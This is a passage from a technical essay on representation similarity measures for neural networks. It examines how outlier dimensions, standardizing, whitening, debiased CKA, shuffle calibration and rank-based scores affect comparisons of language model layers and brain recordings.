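Standardizing turns covariances into correlations. Writing $r$ for the correlation between two columns, linear CKA becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{std}}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_j\sum_k r(x_j,y_k)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sum_k r(x_j,x_k)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\sum_k r(y_j,y_k)^2}}.$$

If a layer's dimensions are uncorrelated, each accounts for $1/d$ of the squared variance after standardizing, or 0.13% in a layer of 768. For the two layers that share only the outlier, the numerator has a single entry of 1 and each norm is $\sqrt{768}$, so the score is $1/768$, about 0.001. The two layers that differ only in one enlarged dimension become identical again, because standardizing returns that dimension to its original size. With private outliers, 767 of the 768 dimensions match, so the score is $767/768$.

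Each layer has to be divided by its own standard deviations. Dividing both layers by the standard deviations of the layer without the enlarged dimension would leave that dimension ten times too large in the other layer, and the score would stay at 0.30.

Standardizing gives every column the same variance, but a pattern shared by many columns still counts many times. In the two networks that each copy a different feature a hundred times, every column already has variance 1, so standardizing leaves CKA at 0.09. Small groups of columns that share a pattern have little effect on CKA. Three such columns, as seem to occur in the middle layers of GPT-2, form one direction of variance 3 after standardizing and hold about 1% of the weight.

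*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared language models before and after further training on reasoning. The study computed linear CKA on every layer's token activations. It also correlated each dimension of one model's activations with the same dimension of the other's and averaged the results, which gives every dimension equal weight whatever its variance. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, both scores fell after supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. Both were much higher after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, although a long run of reinforcement learning lowered the per-dimension correlations more than it lowered CKA.

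The broad agreement suggests that outliers alone did not produce the low CKA after supervised fine-tuning. It does not isolate the effect of standardizing, because the per-dimension correlation also falls when a feature moves from one coordinate to another. Timkey and van Schijndel found standardizing the most successful of their corrections, but they tested it on cosine similarity, not CKA.

### A first token after standardizing

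A column can have variance 1 and still describe almost nothing but the first token. Suppose a column has the value $M$ on the first token of every 128-token text and 0 on the others. Its mean is $M/128$ and its standard deviation is $M\sqrt{127}/128$, so after standardizing the first token lies

$$\frac{M - M/128}{M\sqrt{127}/128} = \sqrt{127} \approx 11.3$$

standard deviations from the mean. $M$ cancels, so this holds whether the massive activation is 50 or 5,000. First tokens still supply 99.2% of the column's variance.

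After standardizing, a column with one extreme value does little harm to linear CKA, because its squared-variance share falls from nearly 100% to that of an ordinary column. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token's vector was about 35 times as long as a typical token's. Standardizing over a text of 1,000 tokens would put the first token 31.6 standard deviations from the mean in each of its two extreme columns. If its other values are ordinary, its vector would then be only about 1.2 times as long as a typical one.

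The problem returns if the first token is extreme in many columns. After standardizing, those columns are nearly copies of one another, because each mainly marks which tokens come first. In a layer of 768 dimensions, 27 of them would together hold half of the weight. RSA with squared Euclidean distance is more exposed than CKA because it also responds to a column's kurtosis, which standardizing does not change. One column with an extreme first token therefore counts as much as 32 ordinary ones, though that is still only 4% of the variation in a 768-dimensional layer. Researchers can avoid both problems by excluding the rows with massive activations, but they have to do so before computing the means and standard deviations.

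### Deleting, clipping and the model's own normalization

Deleting the largest coordinates reduces their weight to zero, but the researcher has to choose a cutoff. If a layer has one outlier of variance 100 and another of variance 64, deleting only the larger one leaves the other with 84% of the weight. The researcher also has to decide whether to delete the same coordinates from both layers or each layer's own largest. Deleting each layer's own largest can remove information from one layer that remains in the other.

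Deleting top principal components works for an outlier in any direction, but it can also remove much of what CKA measures. In *Geometric Stability*, removing the leading component lowered CKA between the original and modified representations to 0.27. The square of that score is the share of squared variance left, so the component had held about 93%, as much as the outlier of variance 100 in the examples here. The drop in CKA doesn't show whether the deleted component was an artifact or the main thing the network had learned.

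Clipping replaces every value beyond some limit with the limit itself. It changes only the recorded activations, not the model's computation. With a limit of 3, the outlier of variance 100 keeps a variance of about 7.6 and a squared-variance share of 7%. But 76% of its values now sit exactly at the limit, so the column records little more than each value's sign. Clipping suits massive activations better, since an extreme value on one token in 128 shrinks to 3 and the column becomes ordinary. The columns should be centered first, because clipping would otherwise turn a dimension that varies between 900 and 1,100 into a constant, which centering would then remove.

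Activations read after the model's normalization layer are exactly the values the next part of the network receives, but they can still be dominated by an outlier dimension. Most current language models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division scales all of a token's coordinates by the same factor, so it does little to reduce an outlier dimension's share of the weight. Ignoring the gains, the outlier of variance 100 holds 90% of the weight after the division, compared with 93% before.

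RMSNorm shrinks an extreme token much more than an ordinary one because it gives every row the same length. In a layer 4,096 wide, a first token with one massive activation has a value of about 64 in that column after normalization and almost nothing elsewhere. The column's squared-variance share can exceed 99.9% before normalization, but with texts of 128 tokens it is about 20% afterward. Because the rows have equal length, linear CKA on the normalized activations is the same as centered RSA with cosine distance, so a large constant coordinate affects CKA too.

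The learned gains can shrink or enlarge an outlier column, so the shares must be measured in each model. In *Beyond Output Matching*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare the outputs of whole transformer blocks. They avoid activations from just before a normalization step, partly because scale and outliers affect these strongly. But in a model such as Qwen3-4B, which they use, a block's output is the residual stream itself, and the next block normalizes it only when reading it. Their rule may therefore not exclude the outliers.

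### Outliers that do not lie on an axis

Standardizing works on columns, so the result depends on which directions the columns happen to represent. Suppose the outlier direction of variance 100 is spread evenly over $m$ of a layer's 768 axes, and every other direction has variance 1. Each of the $m$ columns has variance $1 + 99/m$. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks them all equally, but they stay correlated, and their shared direction keeps a variance of

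$$\frac{100\,m}{m+99}.$$

| Axes that the outlier direction covers | Its variance after standardizing | Its squared-variance share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 10% |
| 50 | 33.6 | 61% |
| 100 | 50.3 | 78% |
| 768 | 88.6 | 93% |

In the last row every column has the same variance, so standardizing multiplies the whole matrix by a constant and CKA does not change. If a researcher first rotates the layer so that its axes are its principal components, standardizing is the same as whitening it fully. The effect of standardizing therefore depends on the axes and can range from no change in CKA to that of full whitening.

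Standardizing each dimension can lower the linear CKA between two layers that started with a CKA of 1. For example, suppose one layer has an outlier on a single axis, and the other is a copy rotated so that the outlier is spread across all 768 axes. Their Gram matrices are equal, so their CKA is 1. Standardizing removes the outlier from the first layer but leaves it intact in the second, and CKA falls to 0.30.

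Whether standardizing catches real outliers depends on where they lie. The outliers that Elhage and colleagues measured lay along the axes, so standardizing should catch them. Chan and colleagues fitted the best rotation from one model's activations to another's and scored how close it came to a one-to-one matching of coordinates, with 1 being perfect. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the coordinates of two small Qwen2.5 models almost in place (0.95 and 0.99). The score fell to 0.16 after a long reinforcement learning run and 0.11 after supervised fine-tuning. Coordinates mixed heavily in those two comparisons, so standardizing each model along its own axes is harder to justify there. But a low score doesn't prove that the outliers moved, because a few coordinates could stay in place while the rest mix.

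### Noise dimensions and sample size

Standardizing shrinks high-variance dimensions, but it also enlarges low-variance ones, which can amplify noise. Suppose two layers share 100 dimensions of variance 1, and their other 668 dimensions hold independent noise of variance 0.01. Linear CKA is 0.999, which is fair because the layers share most of their variance. Standardizing gives the noise the same variance as the signal, and the score drops to $100/768$, or 0.13.

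A researcher usually can't tell whether a low-variance dimension holds noise or a small but useful feature. Dimensions that never vary cause a division by zero, and the usual fix is to drop them or add a small constant to the standard deviation. A constant close to the typical standard deviation would also limit how much standardizing amplifies noise in low-variance dimensions, but it would leave some differences in scale.

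The number of samples matters more after standardizing. The ordinary estimator of CKA overstates similarity more when the effective dimension is large relative to the number of samples, and standardizing raises the effective dimension from about 70 to 768 in the layer with one outlier of variance 100. For two unrelated layers compared on 1,000 samples, each with its own outlier, the ordinary estimator gives about 0.07 before standardizing and about 0.43 afterwards, though the true value is 0 in both cases.

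For the pair that shares only the outlier, standardizing with 1,000 rows would therefore lower the score from 0.93 to 0.43, not 0.001. With 10,000 rows, it would fall to 0.07. The problem is worse in current models because they are wider. With 1,000 rows, two unrelated standardized layers of 5,120 dimensions score about 0.84. Debiased CKA removes this error, so standardized comparisons should use it too.

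### Full whitening

Whitening rotates a layer onto its principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so every direction ends up with the same variance. Unlike standardizing, it handles outliers in any direction. It also reduces a hundred copies of a feature to a single direction, which raises the score between the two networks with duplicated features from 0.09 to 1.

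Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA on whitened layers is the mean squared canonical correlation, up to a factor that depends on the two widths:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \mathrm{CKA}(Q_XQ_X^\top,\, Q_YQ_Y^\top)\,\sqrt{\frac{p_2}{p_1}}$$

Here $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are the whitened layers, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their widths, with $p_1 \le p_2$. The two scores are the same when the layers have equal width. Whitening only one layer gives the score for predicting the other layer from it by linear regression, again up to a factor.

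Whitened CKA also shares the main defect of canonical correlation methods, which can't tell full-rank layers apart when there are too few rows. Any two full-rank layers of 768 dimensions score exactly 1 with 769 rows or fewer. With 1,000 rows, two unrelated layers still score about 0.77, higher than the 0.43 they score after standardizing.

Nicolini chose linear CKA over these methods for this reason in a 2026 blog post analyzing Qwen3.6-27B. The model has 5,120 dimensions, and he computed CKA separately on each generated answer. Whitening would give every pair of layers the same score unless the answer had more than 5,000 tokens. He describes 1,000 to 100,000 tokens as too few for canonical correlation. That is too pessimistic for 100,000 tokens, where two unrelated layers of that width would score only about 0.05.

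Whitening enlarges noise even more readily than standardizing, because a layer can have directions of tiny variance even when no single coordinate does. To avoid this, SVCCA, a canonical correlation method from 2017, first discards the smallest components, keeping enough to explain a fixed proportion of the variance (99% is recommended). Outliers can make this rule discard too much. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive dimensions carry about 99.5% of the variance in a sample of 128-token texts, assuming that only first tokens are extreme and that the other values are normally distributed with the reported median. SVCCA would then keep only one component, which separates first tokens from the rest, and discard everything else.

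Kornblith and colleagues point to an older variant, the canonical ridge, which with suitable scaling covers the whole range between canonical correlation and linear CKA. It adds a constant $\kappa$ to each component's variance $\lambda$ before dividing, so the component ends up with variance

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the outlier of variance 100 shrinks to 0.99, an ordinary component to 0.5 and a noise component of variance 0.01 to about 0.01. The outlier's weight in the 768-dimensional layer falls to 0.5%. The layers with 100 shared dimensions and 668 noisy ones still score 0.997, compared with 0.13 after standardizing. The score stays the same under rotation. However, the researcher has to choose $\kappa$. A $\kappa$ far below the ordinary variances amounts to full whitening, and one far above the outlier's variance amounts to untreated CKA. The median variance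 of the components seems a sensible starting point, since an outlier hardly affects it.

### Whether variance should count

All these treatments assume that a direction's large variance is a nuisance. Kornblith and colleagues argue the opposite, mainly because of how training works. Gradient descent on a linear model fits the directions of largest input variance first. If training stops early, or if the model has more parameters than the data can determine, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs. A layer trained on one representation would then learn something different from a layer trained on a stretched copy, even though both contain the same information.

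They also note that distances between activations have been useful in image generation, for example in style transfer, and these distances depend mostly on the large components. In transformers, they found differences in scale between attention and feed-forward sublayers that canonical correlation did not detect.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives an argument against this view, at least for networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Multiplying such a unit's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, so the unit's scale is arbitrary. Changing the outgoing weights generally cannot undo a rotation of the units' inputs.

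Godfrey and colleagues transformed the values entering one layer's ReLU step in a five-layer image classifier, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. Randomly reordering and rescaling the units reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. Linear CKA, by contrast, ignores rotation but changes when single units are rescaled. Godfrey and colleagues therefore propose a version of CKA that ignores the order and scale of units but not their rotation, much like CKA after standardizing.

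This argument applies only in part to the residual stream of a transformer. Godfrey and colleagues explain that layers joined by residual connections must all undergo the same transformation to preserve the network's function. A transformer therefore can't enlarge dimension 1423 at one depth and undo the change in the next layer. When a dimension grows between two depths of one model, some layer wrote that growth into the stream, so there is a reason for a comparison of those depths to reflect it. Between two separately trained models, the scale of a dimension is closer to arbitrary, apart from its effect on normalization.

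Because outlier dimensions play a role in normalization, a model may need one to be large even when its variation from token to token hardly matters, as with the massive activations of LLaMA2-13B. Variance is therefore an unreliable guide to what a transformer uses, but weighting every dimension equally would also be wrong for a model like Pythia-12B, which needs its outliers to predict accurately.

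Tu and colleagues' experiments give some support to each side. They trained 4-bit language models to reproduce the outputs of the 16-bit originals. For Nemotron 3 Nano, training on outputs alone raised accuracy on a mathematics contest from 85.0% to 87.9%, even though CKA with the original fell from 0.993 to 0.958 on average and from 0.983 to 0.740 in the last layer. Adding a training term that rewarded high linear CKA brought the average back up to 0.994 and raised accuracy slightly, to 88.3%. The term helped Qwen3-4B more, raising accuracy from 68.5% to 72.3%. Preserving the high-variance directions was therefore useful, or at least harmless, but the experiment doesn't show whether a standardized version of the term would have done better.

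*Geometric Stability* cites a 2024 result by Harvey and colleagues that helps explain why neither side is entirely right. Both CKA and canonical correlation measure how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks. A readout penalized for large weights relies on high-variance directions, because small weights suffice there. Without the penalty, scale makes no difference. The later layers of a transformer fall between these two cases, because their weights are limited in size but they can learn during training to ignore an outlier dimension.

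## What debiased CKA corrects and what it leaves

With few inputs, linear CKA gives high scores to representations that have nothing in common. Debiased CKA corrects this error, which isn't caused by outlier dimensions, but it doesn't reduce the weight of an outlier dimension. Two layers that share only the outlier of variance 100 still score about 0.93.

### Why unrelated representations look alike

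Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the inner product of an input with itself, so it is positive, and in a wide layer it is large. The off-diagonal entries are inner products of different inputs and are negative about as often as positive. Even two unrelated layers therefore both have large positive diagonal entries, which raises the cosine similarity of their Gram matrices.

For independent Gaussian data with $p$ dimensions of variance 1 in each layer, a diagonal entry is about $p$, and an off-diagonal entry has an average square of $p$. When one multiplies $K$ and $L$ entry by entry, the diagonal adds about $np^2$ and the off-diagonal products cancel on average. Each matrix has a squared norm of about $np^2 + n^2p$, so

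$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p} = \frac{p}{n+p}.$$

With 768 dimensions, two unrelated layers score 0.75 on 256 inputs, 0.43 on 1,000 and 0.07 on 10,000. Lowering the score to 0.01 would take about 76,000 inputs.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version for layers of different widths. Smilde and colleagues had derived it in 2008 for the RV coefficient, an older statistic that is equal to linear CKA:

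$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_1}{n+1+p_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{n+1+p_2}}$$

Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed near zero, while ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns. The formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71 for ordinary CKA, which would approach 1 only if both matrices became wider.

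When the dimensions have unequal variances, the effective dimension $D$ takes the place of $p$. An outlier therefore makes the small-sample bias smaller. The layer with one outlier of variance 100 has an effective dimension of about 70, so two unrelated layers of this kind score 0.21 on 256 inputs, not 0.75. For two layers with the same effective dimension and a true CKA of $t$, the ordinary score is approximately

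$$s \approx t + (1-t)\,\frac{D}{n+D}.$$

The next table adds the small-sample bias to the earlier comparisons of 768-dimensional layers. The last column is the value that debiased CKA estimates.

| Comparison | Ordinary CKA, 256 inputs | Ordinary CKA, 1,000 inputs | True CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, no outliers | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Unrelated, each with its own outlier | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 |
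| Shared outlier, everything else unrelated | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Identical, but one dimension enlarged tenfold in one layer | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Identical, plus a private outlier in each layer | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

In the last two rows, debiasing moves the score further from how similar a person would judge the layers to be, because the small-sample bias had been offsetting part of the drop that the outliers cause.

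RSA hardly has this problem, because it leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance. In simulations in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the RSA score of unrelated representations stayed near zero at every width.

### The unbiased estimator, term by term

Debiased CKA replaces the three HSIC values in the CKA formula, one in the numerator and two in the denominator, with an estimator from Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*. They wanted to choose useful input features for a classifier, not to compare neural networks. For $m$ inputs, their estimator is

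$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} + \frac{A\,B}{(m-1)(m-2)} - \frac{2}{m-2}\sum_i a_i b_i\right].$$

Here $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and the other symbols are totals of their entries.

- The first sum multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. It measures agreement between the matrices without counting any input's similarity to itself.
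- $A$ is the sum of all entries of $\tilde K$ and $B$ is the sum of all entries of $\tilde L$, so the second term multiplies the two grand totals.
- $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the totals of row $i$ in $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. The third term multiplies each input's two row totals and sums over the inputs.

The second and third terms do the centering. Ordinary centering subtracts row and column averages that include the diagonal, so it would bring self-similarity back in. Subtracting the column means from the activations beforehand does not change the result. The estimator needs at least four inputs because of the divisor $m(m-3)$.

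An example with four inputs shows the effect of debiasing. Suppose each representation has a single dimension, with values 1, 1, −1, −1 in one and 1, −1, 1, −1 in the other. The two are uncorrelated, so ordinary CKA is 0. The three terms of the debiased estimator are −4, $16/6$ and −4, which add up to −5.33, and dividing by 4 gives −1.33. Comparing either representation with itself gives 2.67, so debiased CKA is −1.33/2.67, or −0.5.

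The estimator only has to be right on average, so it can give uncorrelated data a score of −0.5 instead of 0. If the four values of the second representation are shuffled at random, a third of the shuffles match the first representation up to a change of sign and score 1. The rest are uncorrelated with it and score −0.5, so the average is 0.

| Estimator | Score when the values match (1/3 of shuffles) | Score otherwise (2/3 of shuffles) | Average |
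|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Center first, then drop the diagonal | 1 | −0.33 | 0.11 |
| Song and colleagues | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The estimator in the middle row comes from Lange and colleagues (2022). *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) lists it among the 12 variants of CKA found in five code packages. The variants differ in the kernel, the HSIC estimator and the final scaling, and can give very different scores for the same two datasets. If a paper reports "CKA" without naming the estimator, readers can't tell whether its scores contain the small-sample bias.

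Debiased CKA is still not exactly unbiased, because it is a ratio of unbiased estimates, but the remaining bias is usually small. Song and colleagues prove that their estimate of HSIC converges to the true value as the sample grows. Their proof assumes that no entry of the Gram matrix exceeds 1, whereas the inner products of raw transformer activations can reach the millions.

### A score of 0.98 for an untrained GPT-2

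Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) ran into the bias in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)* while trying to convert one network into another. Their method replaces the parts of a trained network one at a time and trains each new part to have a high CKA with the part it replaces. In one experiment, each block of GPT-2 Small had to match three blocks of GPT-2 Large.

Randomly initialized GPT-2 Small blocks had a CKA of 0.98 with the trained GPT-2 Large blocks, so training on CKA could raise the score by at most 0.02, and it barely helped the finished model. Subramaniam and colleagues plotted the Gram matrices for five batches of 256 texts and found that the few values much higher than the rest were self-similarities on the diagonal. They switched to the estimator of Song and colleagues. The converted GPT-2 Small then reached a perplexity of 24.98 on Wikipedia text, compared with 28.01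 for the same model trained from scratch with the same computation (lower is better).

Their paper misprints the estimator, with the sum from the first term in the numerator of all three terms. As printed, the terms add up to a constant times the first one. The constant cancels in CKA, leaving a cosine similarity of the off-diagonal entries without centering. The formula earlier in this section is equivalent to the original, which Cloos and colleagues also print. It is unclear from the misprint which version the code used.

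The small-sample formula could account for 0.98 if each row of the activation matrix was a whole text, but not if each row was a single token. The paper describes flattening the token dimension, scaling each row to length 1 and using batches of 256 texts, each 128 tokens long. Its notation gives the matrix one row per text. A flattened text has $128 \times 768 = 98{,}304$ numbers in GPT-2 Small and $128 \times 1{,}280 = 163{,}840$ in GPT-2 Large. With 256 rows, the formula predicts 0.998 for unrelated Gaussian data of these widths. Correlations in real activations lower the prediction, but it would still be 0.98 if each layer had an effective dimension of about 12,500. With one row per token, there would be 32,768 rows and the formula would predict only 0.03.

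Under the more natural reading of the paper, the small-sample bias is thus large enough to explain the whole score, but Subramaniam and colleagues report no debiased score for the same untrained blocks, so they didn't test whether it does. They also didn't look for outlier dimensions. Some of the similarity may be real, because both networks read the same texts and even an untrained transformer preserves information about which token is at each position. In the paper's other conversions, such as turning GPT-2 into a recurrent network, debiased CKA did no better than ordinary CKA, and sometimes worse.

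### Outlier tokens after debiasing

Removing the diagonal helps when a single token is extreme, such as when comparing layers on one text whose first token has a massive activation. The next table repeats the earlier example of 1,000 tokens in 768 dimensions with debiased scores.

| Norm of the token, relative to a typical one | Layers share only this token: ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA | Layers differ only in this token: ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
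|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Debiasing removes the inflation in the third column, leaving random variation of up to about 0.03 in either direction. It corrects only part of the drop on the right, because setting the diagonal to zero deletes the extreme token's inner product with itself but not its inner products with the other 999 tokens, which also grow with its norm.

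The correction fails almost completely when there is more than one text. In models such as Qwen3-4B, the first tokens of different texts have nearly the same vector, so their inner products are about as large as their squared norms. These inner products are off the diagonal, so the estimator keeps them. Suppose two layers share only the first-token pattern, and a first token's vector is 20 times as long as a typical token's. Debiased CKA is about 0 on a single text of 128 tokens but 0.998 on two such texts, because the one pair of first tokens contributes more than all the other pairs combined.

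The jump from 0 to 0.998 is consistent with the estimator's guarantee, which assumes that the rows are independent draws. Tokens from one text aren't independent, and a sample with only one first token can't contain a pair of them. The true CKA over many texts is above 0.999, so 0.998 is the accurate score, but it isn't informative about the other tokens.

### Shuffled brain recordings

Murphy and colleagues tested how the bias affects comparisons in practice, using brain recordings from people looking at pictures of objects. They used fMRI recordings from three people who saw 720 pictures, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from three participants in an experiment with 1,854 pictures. They compared the recordings with layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. They then repeated each comparison with the rows of the recordings shuffled so that the pictures no longer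 matched, and with an array of random numbers of the same shape in place of the recordings.

Ordinary CKA was high for the random numbers. It was only slightly higher for the real fMRI recordings than for the shuffled ones, and it was equal for real and shuffled MEG recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for the real fMRI recordings. It also reproduced a known pattern in which early visual areas match early layers of the classifiers and later areas match later layers. It showed no similarity between the MEG recordings and the classifiers.

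Comparisons across brain areas are especially prone to the bias because the areas differ in size. The primary visual cortex had 997 measurement points on average, and one face-selective area had 112. By the formula, random data of the first size would score about twice as high as random data of the second against any layer of either classifier. The same bias affects comparisons of one language model layer with layers from models of different widths.

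Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure of brain data, since shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers. A difference in effective dimension is a simpler explanation. Shuffling the rows doesn't change the variances of the measurement points or the correlations between them, so the recordings keep their effective dimension, which is lower than that of random numbers. This would also explain why random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as the recordings at each measurement point scored like other random numbers, since they lack the correlations that lower the effective dimension.

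### Correcting for sampled features

Recordings of single neurons have a further problem, because electrodes reach only a small fraction of a brain area. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low. The numerator compares two different sets of neurons, and missing some of them doesn't shift it on average. Each term of the denominator compares a set of neurons with itself, so every recorded neuron meets itself and makes the denominator too large. If both areas have many neurons of equal variance, debiased CKA shrinks by a factor of about

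$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}},$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the effective dimensions of the full populations. Chun and colleagues tested this on artificial populations with a true CKA of 1. With 200 recorded neurons on each side and an effective dimension of 300, the formula gives a score of 0.40. Debiased CKA followed the prediction, while their own estimator recovered a score close to 1.

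Their estimator leaves out the products of a neuron with itself, just as the estimator of Song and colleagues leaves out the products of an input with itself. For transformers, the correction is usually unnecessary, because researchers can record every dimension of a layer. It could matter if someone kept only a random subset of dimensions to save memory. Taking a different 500 dimensions from each of two very wide layers with an effective dimension of 1,000 would cut the score to a third.

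However, the method treats dimensions as interchangeable draws from a large population, and an outlier dimension is not interchangeable with the others. A random subset of 500 out of 4,096 dimensions has a 12% chance of containing any particular outlier, so the score would depend mostly on whether the subset included it. The estimator would also break down on the uncorrelated layers used as examples here, because its denominator sums only the squared covariances between different dimensions, which are all close to zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports a consistent result on data with independent columns, where the estimator stayed near its maximum whenever there was some shared signal and fluctuated widely around zero when there was none.

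### Calibrating a score against shuffled inputs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the bias without a formula for it. Its method shuffles the rows of one representation a few hundred times, recomputes the score each time, and takes the value that only 5% of the scores exceed as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

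For CKA, this calibration gives nearly the same result as debiasing. Solving the earlier approximation $s \approx t + (1-t)b$ for the true CKA $t$, with $b = D/(n+D)$, gives $t \approx (s-b)/(1-b)$, and $\tau$ is slightly larger than $b$. In the paper's simulations, the two corrections agreed closely. Calibration has the advantage of working for any similarity score, and for summaries such as the highest score over all pairs of layers.

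The highest score over all layer pairs needs its own correction because deeper models have more pairs, and the highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs. For each shuffle, the method reorders every layer's data in the same way and records the highest resulting score.

The paper's title refers to a 2024 hypothesis by Huh and colleagues that models become more alike as they grow, even across text and images. The 2026 study tested this on 1,024 image-text pairs, using 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. For each combination, it took the score of the best-matching pair of layers, then correlated these scores, before and after calibration, with the language models' capability.

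| Score | Correlation with capability, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a radial basis function kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |

Before calibration, debiased CKA still rose with capability, probably because debiasing corrects each pair of layers but not the choice of the best pair. After calibration, this trend disappeared. The study reports the same for ordinary linear CKA, but its correlation of 0.45 is well above zero. All 204 combinations still scored significantly above chance, so the vision and language models have something in common, but CKA provides little evidence that they share more as they grow.

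Calibration doesn't correct for outlier dimensions. When two layers share only the outlier of variance 100, shuffling the rows of one layer destroys the match. On 1,000 inputs, the shuffled scores are around 0.07, the threshold is barely higher, and the calibrated score is again 0.93. This score correctly indicates that the layers have more in common than chance would produce, but the test doesn't distinguish one shared number per input from a shared representation.

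A restricted shuffle would work better for first tokens. The 2026 study recommends shuffling only within groups when the samples are grouped, and token positions are groups. If a researcher shuffled first tokens only among first tokens, and other tokens only among other tokens, shuffling would barely change the score of two layers that share only the first-token pattern, so their calibrated score would be about zero. A dimension with a large variance on most tokens has no such groups, so shuffling can't separate its effect from the rest of the layer. The researcher has to standardize or delete such a dimension before computing CKA.

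## Rank-based and neighbour-based scores

An outlier dimension dominates linear CKA because its values are large, so researchers can try scores that use only the order of values or the identity of each input's neighbors. These scores handle a few extreme tokens well, but most are still affected by a dimension that varies widely across all inputs. Ranking the values inside each activation vector gives different results from ranking the distances between vectors.

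### Ranking the values within a vector

Ranking within vectors comes from work on word embeddings. *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019) points out that the cosine similarity of two word vectors is in practice their Pearson correlation across dimensions, which a few extreme coordinates can distort. The paper found heavy outliers in GloVe vectors and much weaker ones in Word2Vec, and recommended Spearman or Kendall correlation when the values are far from normally distributed.

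Ranking replaces the values in a 768-dimensional vector with ranks from 1 to 768. Timkey and van Schijndel note that a rogue dimension tends to get the highest or lowest ranks. In the layer with one outlier of variance 100, the outlier's ranks have about 2.7 times the variance of an ordinary dimension's ranks, and the maximum is three times. Ranking therefore reduces the outlier's share of the summed squared variances from 93% to about 1%, and linear CKA between two layers that share only the outlier falls from 0.93 to about 0.01.

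Ranking can discard information that standardizing keeps. If one coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector varies between 900 and 1,100 while all others stay near 0, it gets rank 768 in every vector. Centering then removes this constant, and any information in the coordinate's variation is lost. Ranking also depends on the axes. If the outlier direction is spread over all 768 coordinates with random signs, it keeps about 90% of the weight after ranking.

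With low-variance noise, ranking does better than standardizing but worse than using the raw values. For the earlier pair of layers with 100 shared dimensions and 668 noise dimensions, CKA is about 0.59 after ranking, compared with 0.13 after standardizing and 0.999 on the raw values.

### Ranking the distances

Spearman RSA ranks distances that already include the outlier dimension's contribution. The table gives an example with four inputs and two layers. Each layer has one ordinary dimension, and the two layers share an outlier dimension, which the table shows in two versions.

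| Input | Ordinary dimension of $X$ | Ordinary dimension of $Y$ | Outlier A: one extreme input | Outlier B: large differences throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 100 | 70 |

In the ordinary dimensions alone, the distances for the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4 are 1, 4, 6, 3, 5 and 2 in $X$ and 4, 1, 6, 3, 2 and 5 in $Y$. The correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.03.

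| Dimensions in both layers | RSA with Pearson correlation | RSA with Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary and outlier A | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary and outlier B | 1.00 | 1 |

With outlier A, the three pairs that include input 4 have distances near 100 and take the top three ranks in both layers. The ordinary dimensions still determine the order within the top three and within the bottom three, so ranking removes part of the false agreement. With outlier B, ranking removes none of it, because the outlier alone puts the six distances at least 10 apart and the ordinary dimension adds less than 1 to any of them, too little to change their order.

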